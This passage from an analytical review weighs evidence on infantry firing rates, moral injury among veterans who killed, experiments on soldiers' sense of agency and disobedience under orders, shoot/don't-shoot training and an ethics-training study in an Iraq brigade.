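Of the veterans who explained why a fellow soldier had not fired, 80% also gave fear as one of the causes. The fear was usually temporary, and a man who froze in his first firefight could be expected to shoot in later ones. Veterans mentioned moral conviction mainly when discussing conscientious objectors, who served as medics or carried ammunition. One veteran remembered a medic who said he would not fire even if the enemy overran the platoon and his friends might die. The others respected him for it. Glenn judges that personal beliefs played a much smaller part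 than Marshall had claimed they did in the Second World War.

The non-firers Marshall interviewed in Korea gave similar explanations. One had seen no target, another could not raise his head because of incoming grenades, a third had a frozen gun, and a fourth was helping to repair a machine gun. None gave the answer Marshall said he had often heard in the previous war: "I saw the enemy; I didn't fire; I don't know why."

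Marshall took that answer as a sign of the horror of killing he thought soldiers brought from civilian life. Even if he was right, this is a strange case of moral restraint, since someone who holds back because he judges the killing wrong can usually say so. The soldier's moral upbringing may have held him back without his knowing it, but he may also just have been frightened or confused.

### Did training raise the firing rate?

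To credit training with the rise, we need figures that measure the same thing in at least two wars. These do not.

| | Firing rate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, Marshall | 15% on average, 25% at best | Men who fired any weapon at the enemy during an engagement | Group interviews, with no surviving tallies |
| Korea, Marshall | Well over 50% | Men in a position to exchange fire who used any weapon | Overall impression from about 50 actions |
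| Korea, Marshall | 37–55% | Men in an average company who took some part in the firing | Reconstructed fights and shows of hands |
| Vietnam, Marshall | Close to 100%, "not unusual" | Infantrymen who engaged the enemy in a firefight | Field studies |
| Vietnam, Glenn | About 84% (individual weapons), 90% (crew-served) | Fellow soldiers who fired in a given engagement | Veterans' estimates in 1987 |

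Marshall's figures come closest to forming a series, because he used the same general method in Korea as in the Second World War and did similar studies in Vietnam. But without the original counts, nobody can show that he applied the same test each time. Glenn's survey has no equivalent for the earlier wars, and he warned that its results would not apply to the Second World War. The Second World War figure is the weakest, and it matters most because if the true rate in 1944 was already well above 25%, the rise that training could explain is much smaller.

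Marshall reported that the firing rate had more than doubled by the winter of 1950–51, but work on TRAINFIRE began only in 1954. Its pop-up targets therefore cannot explain the increase in Korea. They could explain at most the later rise between Korea and Vietnam.

Marshall credited the higher firing rate in Korea partly to training, since instructors had begun to stress firing. But he also pointed to the danger, because American units often faced encirclement and the men knew they had to shoot back to survive. As he had recommended after the Second World War, they shouted to one another during a fight, and in the better companies sergeants and junior officers stayed beside a man until he used his weapon. If that supervision mattered, some of the increase came from the presence of a superior rather than from a reflex learned on the range.

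Kelly Jordan, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2002), accepts Marshall's figures for Korea but not his explanation. According to Chambers's summary, Jordan attributes the higher firing rate to smaller squads and more automatic weapons, not to training based on Marshall's findings. For example, suppose men with automatic rifles always fire and a fifth of the others do. A squad of twelve with one automatic rifle then has a firing rate of about 27%, and a squad of nine with two has a rate of about 38%, even though the other men are no more willing to shoot. Marshall also observed that riflemen in Korea tended to join in when an automatic rifle fired nearby, which would increase the effect.

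Terrain and the type of fighting also affect how many men fire. In a daylight attack along a narrow Korean ridge, sometimes only two or three men at the front could fire. When a company defended a hilltop at night with the enemy on several sides, most of the men fired. A run of defensive battles will therefore raise the average. The fighting in Vietnam was a different mixture of jungle patrols, ambushes and attacks on bases, and riflemen there eventually carried the M-16, which could fire automatically.

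The soldiers' answers may have changed along with their behaviour. Marshall wrote that companies in Korea knew about the issue and were anxious to hear how they compared with the average, which had never happened in the Second World War. The average soldier now regarded firing as "an obligation of honor", and Marshall acknowledged that a few men in each company might be covering up. By the time Brennan went through infantry school, *Men Against Fire* was required reading there. A soldier who has learned that good infantrymen fire is more likely to say he fired when a general asks.

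Training may still have made soldiers readier to shoot, and it would be surprising if all that practice had no effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing men who trained differently but fought in similar conditions with similar weapons. The TRAINFIRE trial compared men who trained differently, but on a range in Georgia rather than in combat. Marshall's figures come from different men in different wars.

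### What a firing rate leaves out

Even if Marshall's figures are correct and training caused the entire rise, they are not enough to calculate d′, the measure of discrimination. Shooting at enemy soldiers in battle is normally lawful, so a rifleman who refuses an order to do it has made a false refusal. The share of men who don't fire is at most a rough upper limit on such refusals, because most of them are loading a gun, treating the wounded or waiting for a target. Calculating d′ also requires knowing how many would refuse an order to shoot prisoners, which the firing rate doesn't measure.

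If training raises the threshold for refusal and leaves unchanged how well soldiers distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, soldiers who refuse fewer lawful orders will also refuse fewer unlawful ones. Applying this argument to firing rates assumes that the earlier non-firers held back because shooting seemed wrong to them. A recruit who freezes in his first firefight and shoots in his second has become less frightened, which need not affect how he would respond to an order to kill a prisoner. Most of the reasons that soldiers gave in Korea and Vietnam are closer to this case. The argument would be stronger if Marshall was right that riflemen in 1944 were inhibited about killing, though even those men might have kept their reluctance to shoot a prisoner.

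The evidence offers a few hints about whether soldiers who fire more also fire less selectively. Marshall reported that troops in Korea generally waited until they were certain a target was hostile, since South Koreans and stray friendly parties often moved in front of their positions. He also reported what he took to be a much higher firing rate than in the previous war, although he noted a good deal of panic firing by inexperienced men at night. The Canadian recruits who shot at noises and hit civilians did worse. In both cases the difficulty was identifying who was there, which does not arise with prisoners.

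## Moral injury in soldiers who have killed

Firing rates don't measure what soldiers think of the killing afterwards. Some veterans feel guilty for decades about having killed, and Kilner argues that they suffer partly because the Army trained them to shoot before judging the act. If he is right, their guilt may suggest that the training bypassed their moral judgement without destroying it.

### What moral injury is

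The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term "moral injury" in the 1990s, after working with Vietnam veterans. His definition, quoted in *The Psychiatric Ramifications of Moral Injury Among Veterans*, is a "betrayal of what is right" by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. If a commander orders a pointless attack to impress his superiors, a soldier who survives it could have a moral injury in Shay's sense without having done anything wrong.

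In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues proposed a broader model that covers acts that violate a person's deepest moral beliefs, whether the person commits them, fails to prevent them or witnesses them. Under this model, a soldier's own conduct can cause the injury, even if it was lawful. Researchers call these events "potentially morally injurious" because many people go through them without lasting harm.

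A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and typical symptoms are flashbacks, nightmares and feeling constantly on edge. Moral injury typically involves guilt, shame and a loss of trust. The two are hard to separate in practice. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, Nilsson, Ohlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed Swedish veterans and found a correlation of 0.71 between their scores for the two conditions. In *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury*, O'Brien, Goodman and colleagues, including Litz (2026), compare moral injury to "a bead of mercury" that looks solid until someone presses on it. They write that researchers disagree on whether it is a syndrome, a diagnosis or a subtype of PTSD.

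Moral injury is not an official mental disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, has a section for conditions that may need a clinician's attention but are not disorders. In September 2025, a category in that section called "Religious or Spiritual Problem" became "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The association had approved the change in December 2024, according to Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which had worked on the proposal. The programme announced in a headline that the DSM now recognises moral injury (Human Flourishing Program, 2025), which is a generous reading because the new category is broader. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* that it may also include moral dilemmas and moral distress.

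### Does killing predict later symptoms?

The psychologist Shira Maguen has led much of the research on this question. One of her studies used data on 1,200 Vietnam veterans from a 1980s government survey. Of these, 47% said they had killed someone in combat or believed they had. *Killing in war associated with PTSD and behavioral and adjustment problems* (2009), a UCSF news release, reports that this group had more PTSD symptoms, more violent behaviour, more trouble with work and relationships, and more dissociation (feeling separated from one's own thoughts or feelings). Maguen said she was surprised by how much the effects of being in combat "faded in comparison" with those of killing.

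Her next study found something closer to the reverse. In *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms*, Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues (2010) analysed health screenings of 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Of these soldiers, 40% said they had killed in combat or had reason to believe that others had died because of their actions. The researchers measured combat exposure by counting how many of the following each soldier reported: being wounded, seeing dead bodies and witnessing a killing.

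The table gives standardised coefficients. Each is the number of standard deviations an outcome rises when killing or combat exposure rises by one standard deviation, with the other factors in the model, such as age and education, held constant.

| Outcome | Killing | Combat exposure |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Depression | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.07 | 0.10 |
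| Anger | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Soldiers who had killed also had 47% higher odds of reporting marital or relationship problems, while combat exposure made no significant difference to those odds. Killing had a small effect on PTSD. Its coefficient of 0.07 means that soldiers who had killed scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar soldiers who had not. Without controls, the gap is about 0.43 standard deviations, so the controls account for roughly two-thirds of it.

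Those controls are crude, and they could make the effect of killing look larger or smaller than it is. Three yes-or-no questions cannot distinguish one firefight from fifty, so some of the apparent effect may come from heavier combat. But a soldier who shoots someone at close range will usually have witnessed a killing too, and in that case the model attributes part of the effect of killing to combat exposure.

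MacNair (2002) analysed the same Vietnam survey as Maguen's 2009 study, so the two are not independent. She found higher PTSD scores among veterans who said they had killed, and the scores remained high when the killing was ordinary combat. Veterans who had taken part in atrocities scored higher still than those who had only seen them, which would suggest that distress rises with the wrongness of the act. But Maguen and colleagues report that when Fontana and Rosenheck (1999) separated killing from other atrocities, the atrocities no longer significantly predicted PTSD.

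Killing probably adds to soldiers' later troubles, though how much is uncertain. The outcomes in these studies also don't match Kilner's claim well. They include anger, drinking and PTSD symptoms, but Maguen's Iraq study did not measure whether soldiers felt guilty or thought the killing was wrong. Its question about killing also did not distinguish between enemy fighters and civilians.

### How common moral injury is

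Nilsson and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 6,000 Swedes who had served abroad, in places such as Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Mali, and 1,940 replied. About a quarter of them, 504, said they had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment. Only eight of the 504 (1.6%) scored at least 37 out of 56 on a symptom scale, the threshold for probable moral injury. About 80% of the 504 scored too low to count as even mild cases.

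American figures are higher. Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, report that 6.0% of 1,232 combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders screened positive for probable moral injury. They also cite a national study of combat veterans that put the figure at 5.9%. These are shares of everyone surveyed, whereas the Swedish 1.6% is a share of those who had faced a moral challenge. As a share of all 1,940 Swedes, the Swedish figure is 0.4% (eight people), which makes the gap between the countries wider.

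Some of the gap may be real, because Sweden screens its soldiers strictly before deployment and 60% of the respondents had seen only light combat. But the studies also used different scales and thresholds. The Swedish threshold, which comes from an Australian sample, is two-thirds of the maximum score, while the American threshold is 38% of the maximum (27 out of 72). Only a third of the Swedes replied, and nobody knows whether the most troubled were more or less likely to answer.

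Older estimates can differ even more because they often didn't measure symptoms. Maguen and Norman note that almost all of the few studies of prevalence used the Moral Injury Events Scale, which covers only whether people have experienced morally troubling events and whether those events bother them. In the survey that Griffin and colleagues describe, 47.3% reported such an event, nearly eight times as many as screened positive. Even exposure is hard to count from a questionnaire. The researchers rejected 279 of the respondents' written descriptions of their events as too vague or irrelevant, including one that listed personal goals the respondent had not achieved.

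### Kilner's argument

Kilner wrote before most of this research. His argument in *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* has four premises:

1. Most people believe that killing is wrong, so without special training most soldiers would choose not to kill the enemy.
2. Modern combat training gets around this belief, because soldiers learn to act before deciding whether to kill.
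3. These soldiers judge the killing afterwards, and those who cannot justify it often suffer guilt and psychological trauma.
4. Leaders have a duty to care for their soldiers, and they can prevent much of this suffering by explaining beforehand why killing enemy soldiers is right.

Kilner concludes that leaders owe their soldiers a moral justification for killing. His justification extends the ordinary case for self-defence, which permits a person to kill someone who has chosen to attack if the attacker threatens life or liberty, the threat is imminent and the defender has no other way to stop it. He argues that enemy soldiers in war meet all four conditions, either as attackers or as their accomplices.

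Kilner argues that soldiers who are sure they are in the right will shoot sooner, in reply to the worry that thinking about the morality of killing will make them hesitate and die. He adds that modern operations often leave the decision to soldiers anyway. Before an attack in Panama in 1989, a battalion commander told his men that their "moral conscience" would have to carry the rules of engagement, as they would have no time to call him. The need to decide alone is a good reason to prepare soldiers for such decisions, but Kilner has no evidence that the preparation makes them shoot sooner.

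Kilner relies heavily on Marshall for the claim that most soldiers are unwilling to kill, although he also cites Stouffer's wartime research and an engineer officer whose platoon did not return fire in the Gulf War. For the claim about training, he relies on accounts of the fighting in Mogadishu in 1993 and on a 1973 study in which Vietnam veterans ranked "being told to fire" as the most important reason they fired. That study is evidence that orders matter, but it does not show whether the veterans judged the orders before obeying them.

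Kilner's early evidence that unjustified killing leads to trauma was a handful of cases. In *The Military Ethicist's Role in Preventing and Treating Combat-related, Perpetration-Induced Psychological Trauma* (Kilner, 2005), he conceded that this evidence had been "largely anecdotal", but he could now cite MacNair's results. Her results link later symptoms to having killed, but not to having killed by reflex, which is the part of the argument that concerns training.

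The weakest part of Kilner's argument is the claim that a justification would help. One of his own cases is Ray, who killed a young Panamanian soldier at close range and kept dreaming that the dead man asked him why. In the dream Ray would answer that it was "either you or us", so he already had the self-defence justification that Kilner wants leaders to teach. In the 2005 paper Kilner compares soldiers to a careful driver who hits a child running into the road. The driver will feel terrible guilt despite having done nothing wrong, and Kilner calls such feelings normal and healthy. If so, a soldier who fully accepts the justification may still feel guilty.

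There is some evidence that changing how veterans think about a killing can help them later. *Treatment for Moral Injury* (Burkman, Gloria and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot trial of the Impact of Killing therapy with 33 veterans. Those who received it improved more on PTSD symptoms than those on a waiting list, and beliefs such as "I deserve to suffer for killing" distressed them less. Therapists challenge some beliefs but treat others, including appropriate guilt, as accurate, and then help veterans work on forgiving themselves and making amends. The veterans received the treatment years after the killing, so the trial is at best indirect support for a lecture given before it.

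### Can teaching that killing is wrong cause the injury?

Some ethicists in the Christian just-war tradition blame moral injury on the belief, which they think is common even among officers, that killing is always wrong but necessary in war. A soldier who believes this must consider himself a wrongdoer after every lawful killing, however carefully he fought. The engineer officer from the Gulf War told Kilner about a first sergeant who fired into a bunker, killed two Iraqis and later attempted suicide twice. The officer added that he did not believe killing in combat had any moral justification. Kilner was not surprised that soldiers felt guilty if their leaders believed this.

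The ethicists' argument has some force, because moral injury depends by definition on what the person believes. A soldier who regards a killing as justified has not violated his own beliefs. But Ray's dreams suggest that a soldier can hold such a belief and still suffer, and the argument is not a test of whether soldiers who learn a different doctrine suffer less.

It also makes moral injury harder to use as a measure of moral restraint. A doctrine that persuades soldiers their killings were right may relieve those who killed lawfully, but it may also relieve some who shot prisoners. An army could therefore lower its rate of moral injury without making its soldiers more likely to refuse an unlawful order. Kilner's version would not justify killing a disarmed prisoner, because his conditions require an imminent threat. The bunker is a less clear case. The first sergeant called on the people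 inside to come out and fired when nobody answered, so he did not know whether they met the conditions.

### From guilt to bypass

A veteran's guilt about a killing shows that he now judges it wrong, or at least feels as if it was. It is evidence that training bypassed his moral judgement only if he was able to judge the killing wrong at the time and his training is the reason this judgement did not stop him.

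Some testimony fits the idea that training erodes moral restraint. Jason Moore, the Somalia veteran who later found it hard to live with having killed, also said that the shooting was "so much like basic training" and that the people he shot were "just targets". But he did not know whether the training made him see them that way, and said another possible reason was that they were too far away for him to see the gore.

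Other veterans may have changed their minds because of something they learned afterwards. The questionnaire that Burkman and colleagues use in therapy, which grew out of group discussions with veterans, includes a wish to have changed the outcome "after seeing the humanity of the person I killed". A soldier who sees this only afterwards may have thought the shot was right when he fired it. Training could have contributed by teaching him to see the person as a target, but it would then have distorted his judgement instead of bypassing it.

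Fear could have the same effect as training. Nilsson and colleagues hypothesize that people who think they are about to die have little capacity for moral reflection, and later blame themselves for decisions they made in that state. This would explain why they found moral injury to be more common among veterans whose frightening event and morally challenging event were the same. Four of these 78 veterans reached the threshold (5.2%), compared with three of the 288 who had experienced the two on separate occasions (1%). If the hypothesis is right, many soldiers who kill in a firefight and regret it would have done the same whatever their training.

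O'Brien and colleagues describe other veterans whose excessive violence came from grief, anger and a desire to avenge dead comrades. Some felt guilty partly because they had enjoyed the violence. O'Brien and colleagues write that such guilt may be appropriate and a sign of an intact conscience. This is evidence that moral judgement can survive even serious wrongdoing. But rage is a different cause from reflexive compliance, and someone who kills for revenge may not have received any order.

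### Soldiers who feel no distress

Most soldiers who experience a morally troubling event have few lasting symptoms. Besides the Swedish 80%, three-quarters of the 645 people whose events Griffin and colleagues accepted as valid had minimal symptoms. Many probably had no reason to feel guilty, because they had done nothing wrong or had only watched. Others may have forgiven themselves, or recovered with help from family and friends. Some may also no longer see anything wrong in what they did, the outcome people who worry about compliance training should fear most.

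Studies of veterans who feel guilty will miss soldiers who lost their moral judgement through training. Suppose 100 soldiers carry out an order to shoot prisoners, and training has bypassed the moral judgement of 50 of them and destroyed it in the rest. If researchers interview only those who later feel guilty, they will meet only soldiers whose judgement was bypassed, and will conclude that conscience survives military training. A similar bias arises whenever the evidence comes from veterans who seek treatment or agree to talk about their regrets.

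Selection also affects comparisons between soldiers who killed and soldiers who did not. Infantrymen kill more often than clerks, and within a platoon the more aggressive men may kill more often than the rest. If the men who killed were already more prone to drinking or anger, they would have more of these problems after the war even if killing had no effect on them. MacNair found that neither heavier fighting nor a tendency to over-report symptoms explained her results, but this does not rule out other differences that existed before the war.

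### Orders and betrayal

Betrayal by leaders, Shay's original subject, produces moral injury without any killing. In the Swedish survey, 39% of those who described a morally challenging event said it involved something they had done or failed to do. Larger shares had watched someone else act wrongly or had felt the effects of it. None of the 62 who described only their own conduct reached the threshold for moral injury. The published percentages imply that all eight who did reach it had described an event involving other people's actions, and that five of them had also described their own. These numbers are very small, and Swedish peacekeepers probably killed far less often than American infantry in Iraq. Still, they show that we cannot infer from a diagnosis of probable moral injury that the person has done something wrong.

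Some of the Swedish accounts bear more directly on obedience than the stories of killing do. One veteran recalled asking to fly a badly wounded civilian woman to the camp hospital and being refused. Another was preparing to rescue a police post under attack when commanders forbade it. These soldiers seem to have thought the orders wrong at the time, but they obeyed. They had time to think, so their obedience does not look like a trained reflex. A better explanation is that they disagreed with the orders but did not think them wrong enough to disobey. The orders were also to hold back, and a soldier who accepts an order to leave civilians without help might still refuse one to shoot them.

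None of these studies compares soldiers who trained in different ways. Maguen's Iraq study compares soldiers who killed with soldiers who did not, and the Swedish survey compares kinds of event. To test Kilner's claim, researchers would need to ask soldiers who had killed in similar circumstances whether they fired by reflex, on command or after deciding to. If reflexive training causes the guilt, those who fired without deciding should feel more of it than those who chose to shoot. That comparison would explain only the guilt. To learn whether the training erodes restraint, researchers would also have to include soldiers who refused a wrongful order, who may not have killed anyone and so may not feel this guilt.

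## Military training that keeps the ability to hold fire or disobey

Soldiers who refuse wrongful orders are hard to study because very few people refuse orders, even in a laboratory. Researchers in Belgium have therefore studied how responsible soldiers feel for what they do under orders, since feeling responsible might make refusal more likely. Others have tried to strengthen restraint directly, by having people practice holding fire or by teaching ethics to units at war.

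### Felt responsibility under orders

*The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on pairs of paid volunteers. Two men sat face to face with a keyboard between them. One was the agent, who could press a key marked "SHOCK" or a key marked "NO SHOCK". The other was the "victim", with electrodes on his left hand. Each shock was painful and earned the agent extra money. In one condition the agent chose freely, and in the other the experimenter told him which key to press. The men swapped roles halfway through.

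People tend to give self-serving answers when asked how much control they had, so the researchers relied mainly on an indirect measure. A tone sounded 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 seconds after each key press, and the agent estimated the delay. In earlier experiments, people judged such delays shorter when they had acted voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain had moved their hand. A shorter estimate therefore suggests a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling that one caused an action and its results.

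The first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians' estimates were about 0.27 standard deviations longer under orders than when they chose freely, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency. It made no difference whether the orders came from an army captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes. The cadets' estimates did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Caspar and colleagues conclude that the cadets had a reduced sense of agency even when free to choose, and attribute this to the military environment.

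Neither conclusion is secure. The researchers scored each man's estimates against his own average, so anyone who gave similar estimates in both conditions would score near zero in both. The scores show that orders made less difference to the cadets, but not whether the cadets felt unusually little agency when free or unusually much under orders. The cadets had also only just begun training, so there had been little time for it to change them. The personality traits the researchers measured did not explain the result, but young men who choose the army may differ from other students in ways the questionnaires did not measure.

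The second study is more informative about long service. It compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets and privates had served for a similar number of years, but the senior cadets had spent about five years learning to command others and to answer for their own actions. Orders lengthened the senior cadets' time estimates much as they had lengthened the civilians', but had no reliable effect on the estimates of the privates or junior cadets.

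The researchers also used scalp electrodes to record the brain's response to the tone, a wave called the N1 that peaks about a tenth of a second after a sound. They interpret a larger N1 as a sign that the person is processing the outcome of his action more fully.

| Average size of the N1 wave, in microvolts | Free choice | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Junior cadets | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Senior cadets | 10.9 | 10.7 |
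| Privates | 7.8 | 6.9 |

Caspar and colleagues suggest that subordinates learn to dampen this response and that officer training restores it. If so, armies could train soldiers to feel more responsible. But the seniors had master's degrees while privates needed only an elementary school certificate, and people with more years of education tend to have a larger N1. The tone also followed every key press, whether or not the victim received a shock, so the N1 does not measure concern for the victim.

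Differences in who dropped out are unlikely to explain the seniors' results, because the junior cadets who later left the academy had shown a stronger sense of agency and larger brain responses than those who stayed. Dropout could help to explain the privates' results, though, if the privates who feel most responsible also tend to leave. To separate the effects of training from those of dropout, researchers would have to test the same recruits before training and again years later, including those who had quit.

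People who give orders may not feel the responsibility that their subordinates lose. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), some volunteers commanded others to deliver the shocks, and the sense of agency fell in both groups. A chain of command could therefore carry out a harmful act without anyone in it fully feeling that the act was their own.

This is relevant to moral restraint only if a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse orders. The 2020 experiments could not test that because almost nobody disobeyed.

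### Cadets who refused to give shocks

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets in their third and fourth years with 56 civilians from an earlier experiment. The researchers got more refusals by telling participants that they did not have to follow the instructions. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot tests without that reminder.

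Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of a victim's hand. In each of two runs, a voice gave 80 orders to send a shock and 40 orders not to, and every shock earned the participant €0.05. The victim was an actor. The shocks made the hand twitch, but the participants did not know the shocks were painless.

Every cadet refused at least one order to send a shock, and six refused more than 90% of these orders. But as a group, the cadets refused somewhat less often than the civilians. In the two runs, 62% and 66% of cadets refused in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75% and 71% of civilians. The cadets also disobeyed fewer of the orders *not* to send a shock. Five civilians sent many shocks against orders, and no cadet did.

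The cadets were therefore more obedient whether the order was harmful or harmless. This looks more like a general readiness to obey than an inability to tell the two kinds of order apart. The two groups are harder to compare because the civilians kept their payments, while the cadets had to give theirs to charity. So the cadets had less selfish reason to send a shock against orders, and perhaps a better excuse for sending one when told to.

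Tricoche and colleagues also report that cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even to spare the victim. They suggest that cadets find it harder to regard disobedience as fully their own act. The evidence for this difference is thin. The test only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and a Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured no difference by about three to one. A second measure based on the same time estimates showed no difference between the groups.

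Better evidence links refusal to felt responsibility. Cadets who refused more often tended to have a stronger sense of agency (a correlation of 0.43), and the relationship was similar among civilians. These cadets also said they felt worse and sorrier about sending shocks, a link that was stronger than among civilians. Tricoche and colleagues think that cadets may need an emotional push to disobey, whereas for civilians a moral reason is enough. But participants rated their feelings after the task, and someone who has refused dozens of orders may describe themselves as more troubled by the shocks to make sense of what they did.

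### Practice in holding fire

The designers of TRAINFIRE had objected to friendly targets because they made trainees hesitate. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, tested whether people could learn to hold fire without becoming worse at shooting. They had 88 young adults play a Nintendo Wii game whose aim was to shoot armed people quickly and spare unarmed civilians.

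One group then spent an hour a day for three days on computer exercises in withholding a response. In a typical exercise of this kind, the player presses a key when a cue appears, but must hold back if a second signal follows a moment later, as it does on some trials. The other group practised finding objects on a screen. When everyone played the shooting game again, the second group's performance had not changed. The first group had improved in both ways Duke Today described, hitting fewer civilians and more of the right targets, so the exercises had not just made people reluctant to shoot.

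Poor attention and difficulty cancelling a movement already begun both predicted how many civilians a player hit, but fidgeting and restlessness did not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*. *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions* (2022) found a similar link in realistic military training scenarios, even after allowing for marksmanship and the number of shots fired.

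It is less clear how well the training carries over to real weapons. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, reported improvements among police officers who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons. Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, found no benefit in a randomised trial whose methods and hypotheses they had registered in advance. Of the 73 students who enrolled, 49 completed the training. In up to six half-hour sessions, students looked for a weapon among five pictures of people. One group had to ignore a distracting red item on half of the trials, while the control group did the same task without it.

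Harris and colleagues then showed everyone pictures of armed and unarmed people and told them to respond only to the armed ones. Both groups got better at telling the two apart, as measured by d′, with no sign that the group that had practised ignoring the distraction improved more. The threshold for shooting did not change reliably in either group. Familiarity with the test could explain the improvement.

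The 2015 result could still hold, because ignoring a red item is different from cancelling a key press. Harris and colleagues also point out that their participants were at home under no pressure, and that the benefits may appear only under stress. But they warn that few studies have tested this training, and that those with positive results may be more likely to be published.

Training that more closely resembles a real confrontation has also given encouraging results. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person* describes 24 people who trained in mock confrontations with non-lethal ammunition. Before the training, seven of them fired on an unarmed person. Afterwards none did, and all 24 still fired on the person who posed a real threat. This evidence is weaker because the study had no control group, so the participants may have improved from having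 taken the test before.

In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, police cadets learned to control their gaze and attention before deciding whether to shoot. They became better at carrying out their responses. But both they and a control group with conventional firearms training performed close to the maximum, so neither group had much room to make fewer mistakes.

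These experiments address a soldier who wants to spare civilians but fails to recognise one or to stop in time. A soldier ordered to shoot a prisoner faces a different problem. Practice in stopping might still help him if he starts to obey by reflex and then realises what he is doing. Nobody has shown this, because no one in these experiments ordered a participant to shoot a civilian.

### Ethics training for a brigade in Iraq

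In surveys of American soldiers in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, fewer than half said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, and about one in seven said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily. A divisional commander responded by ordering ethics training for all his troops. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed the training in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

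The training lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders immediately below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each leader had a script and a set of film clips to start discussion. One clip, from *Platoon*, showed soldiers attacking villagers in a rage. Leaders used another, from *Black Hawk Down*, to discuss how to tell whether a child is a combatant. They also discussed looting, the treatment of wounded enemies and how to report violations.

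Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of two random samples from the brigade. The first sample of 397 soldiers answered three to four months into the deployment, before the training. The second sample of 421 answered three to four months after the training. In both surveys, the questions on conduct covered roughly the previous three months.

| | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
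|---|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes** | | | |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |
| **Reported conduct** | | | |
| Insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
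| Saw a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Stopped a comrade from mistreating a civilian | 5.0% | 2.9% | No |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |

The changes in attitude are large, but they are also the easiest to produce. Soldiers whose commander has just led a discussion on reporting violations know which answer is expected. Saying they would report a friend for killing a civilian is also much easier than doing it, and even after the training more than a third of soldiers did not say they would.

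The figures on conduct matter more, although they too rely on what soldiers were willing to admit. Insults and damage to property became less common. Reports of hitting or kicking civilians also fell, but there were so few (24 before and 14 after) that the fall could be due to chance. The share of soldiers who reported seeing a comrade mistreat a civilian fell by two-thirds. This is the most persuasive figure, because soldiers have less reason to hide other people's misconduct than their own.

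Stopping a comrade is the closest the survey comes to measuring moral restraint. Before the training, 34 soldiers had seen mistreatment and 20 had stopped a comrade. Afterwards, 12 had seen it and 12 had stopped someone. Fewer soldiers intervened after the training, but fewer had seen mistreatment, so they may have become readier to intervene when they had the chance. However, the numbers are tiny, and the soldiers who reported stopping a comrade may not be the same ones who reported seeing mistreatment.

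The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, but Warner and colleagues argue that time alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because soldiers in the wider 2007 survey who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct. They also found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Soldiers who scored ten points higher on the 45-point exposure scale had roughly twice the odds of having hit a civilian or damaged property unnecessarily. PTSD did not predict mistreatment once the researchers accounted for combat exposure.

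However, the second sample may have been describing a calmer period. Half of the first sample had come under attack within three or four months, compared with 51% of the second sample about eleven months into the deployment. If the question about attacks covered the whole deployment, as its wording suggests, the later months were probably much quieter, and misconduct might have fallen without any training.

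The survey also had no question about whether soldiers would refuse an unlawful order. In the training, leaders told their subordinates to treat civilians well, so better conduct afterwards could reflect obedience as much as moral judgement. An obedient brigade with a conscientious commander would give similar answers to a brigade whose soldiers judge for themselves, and the two would differ only if the commander ordered something wrong.

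### The duty to refuse

Soldiers in that position have a legal duty to disobey, at least if the order is plainly criminal. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime can use a superior's order as a defence only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not *manifestly unlawful*. The treaty classes every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

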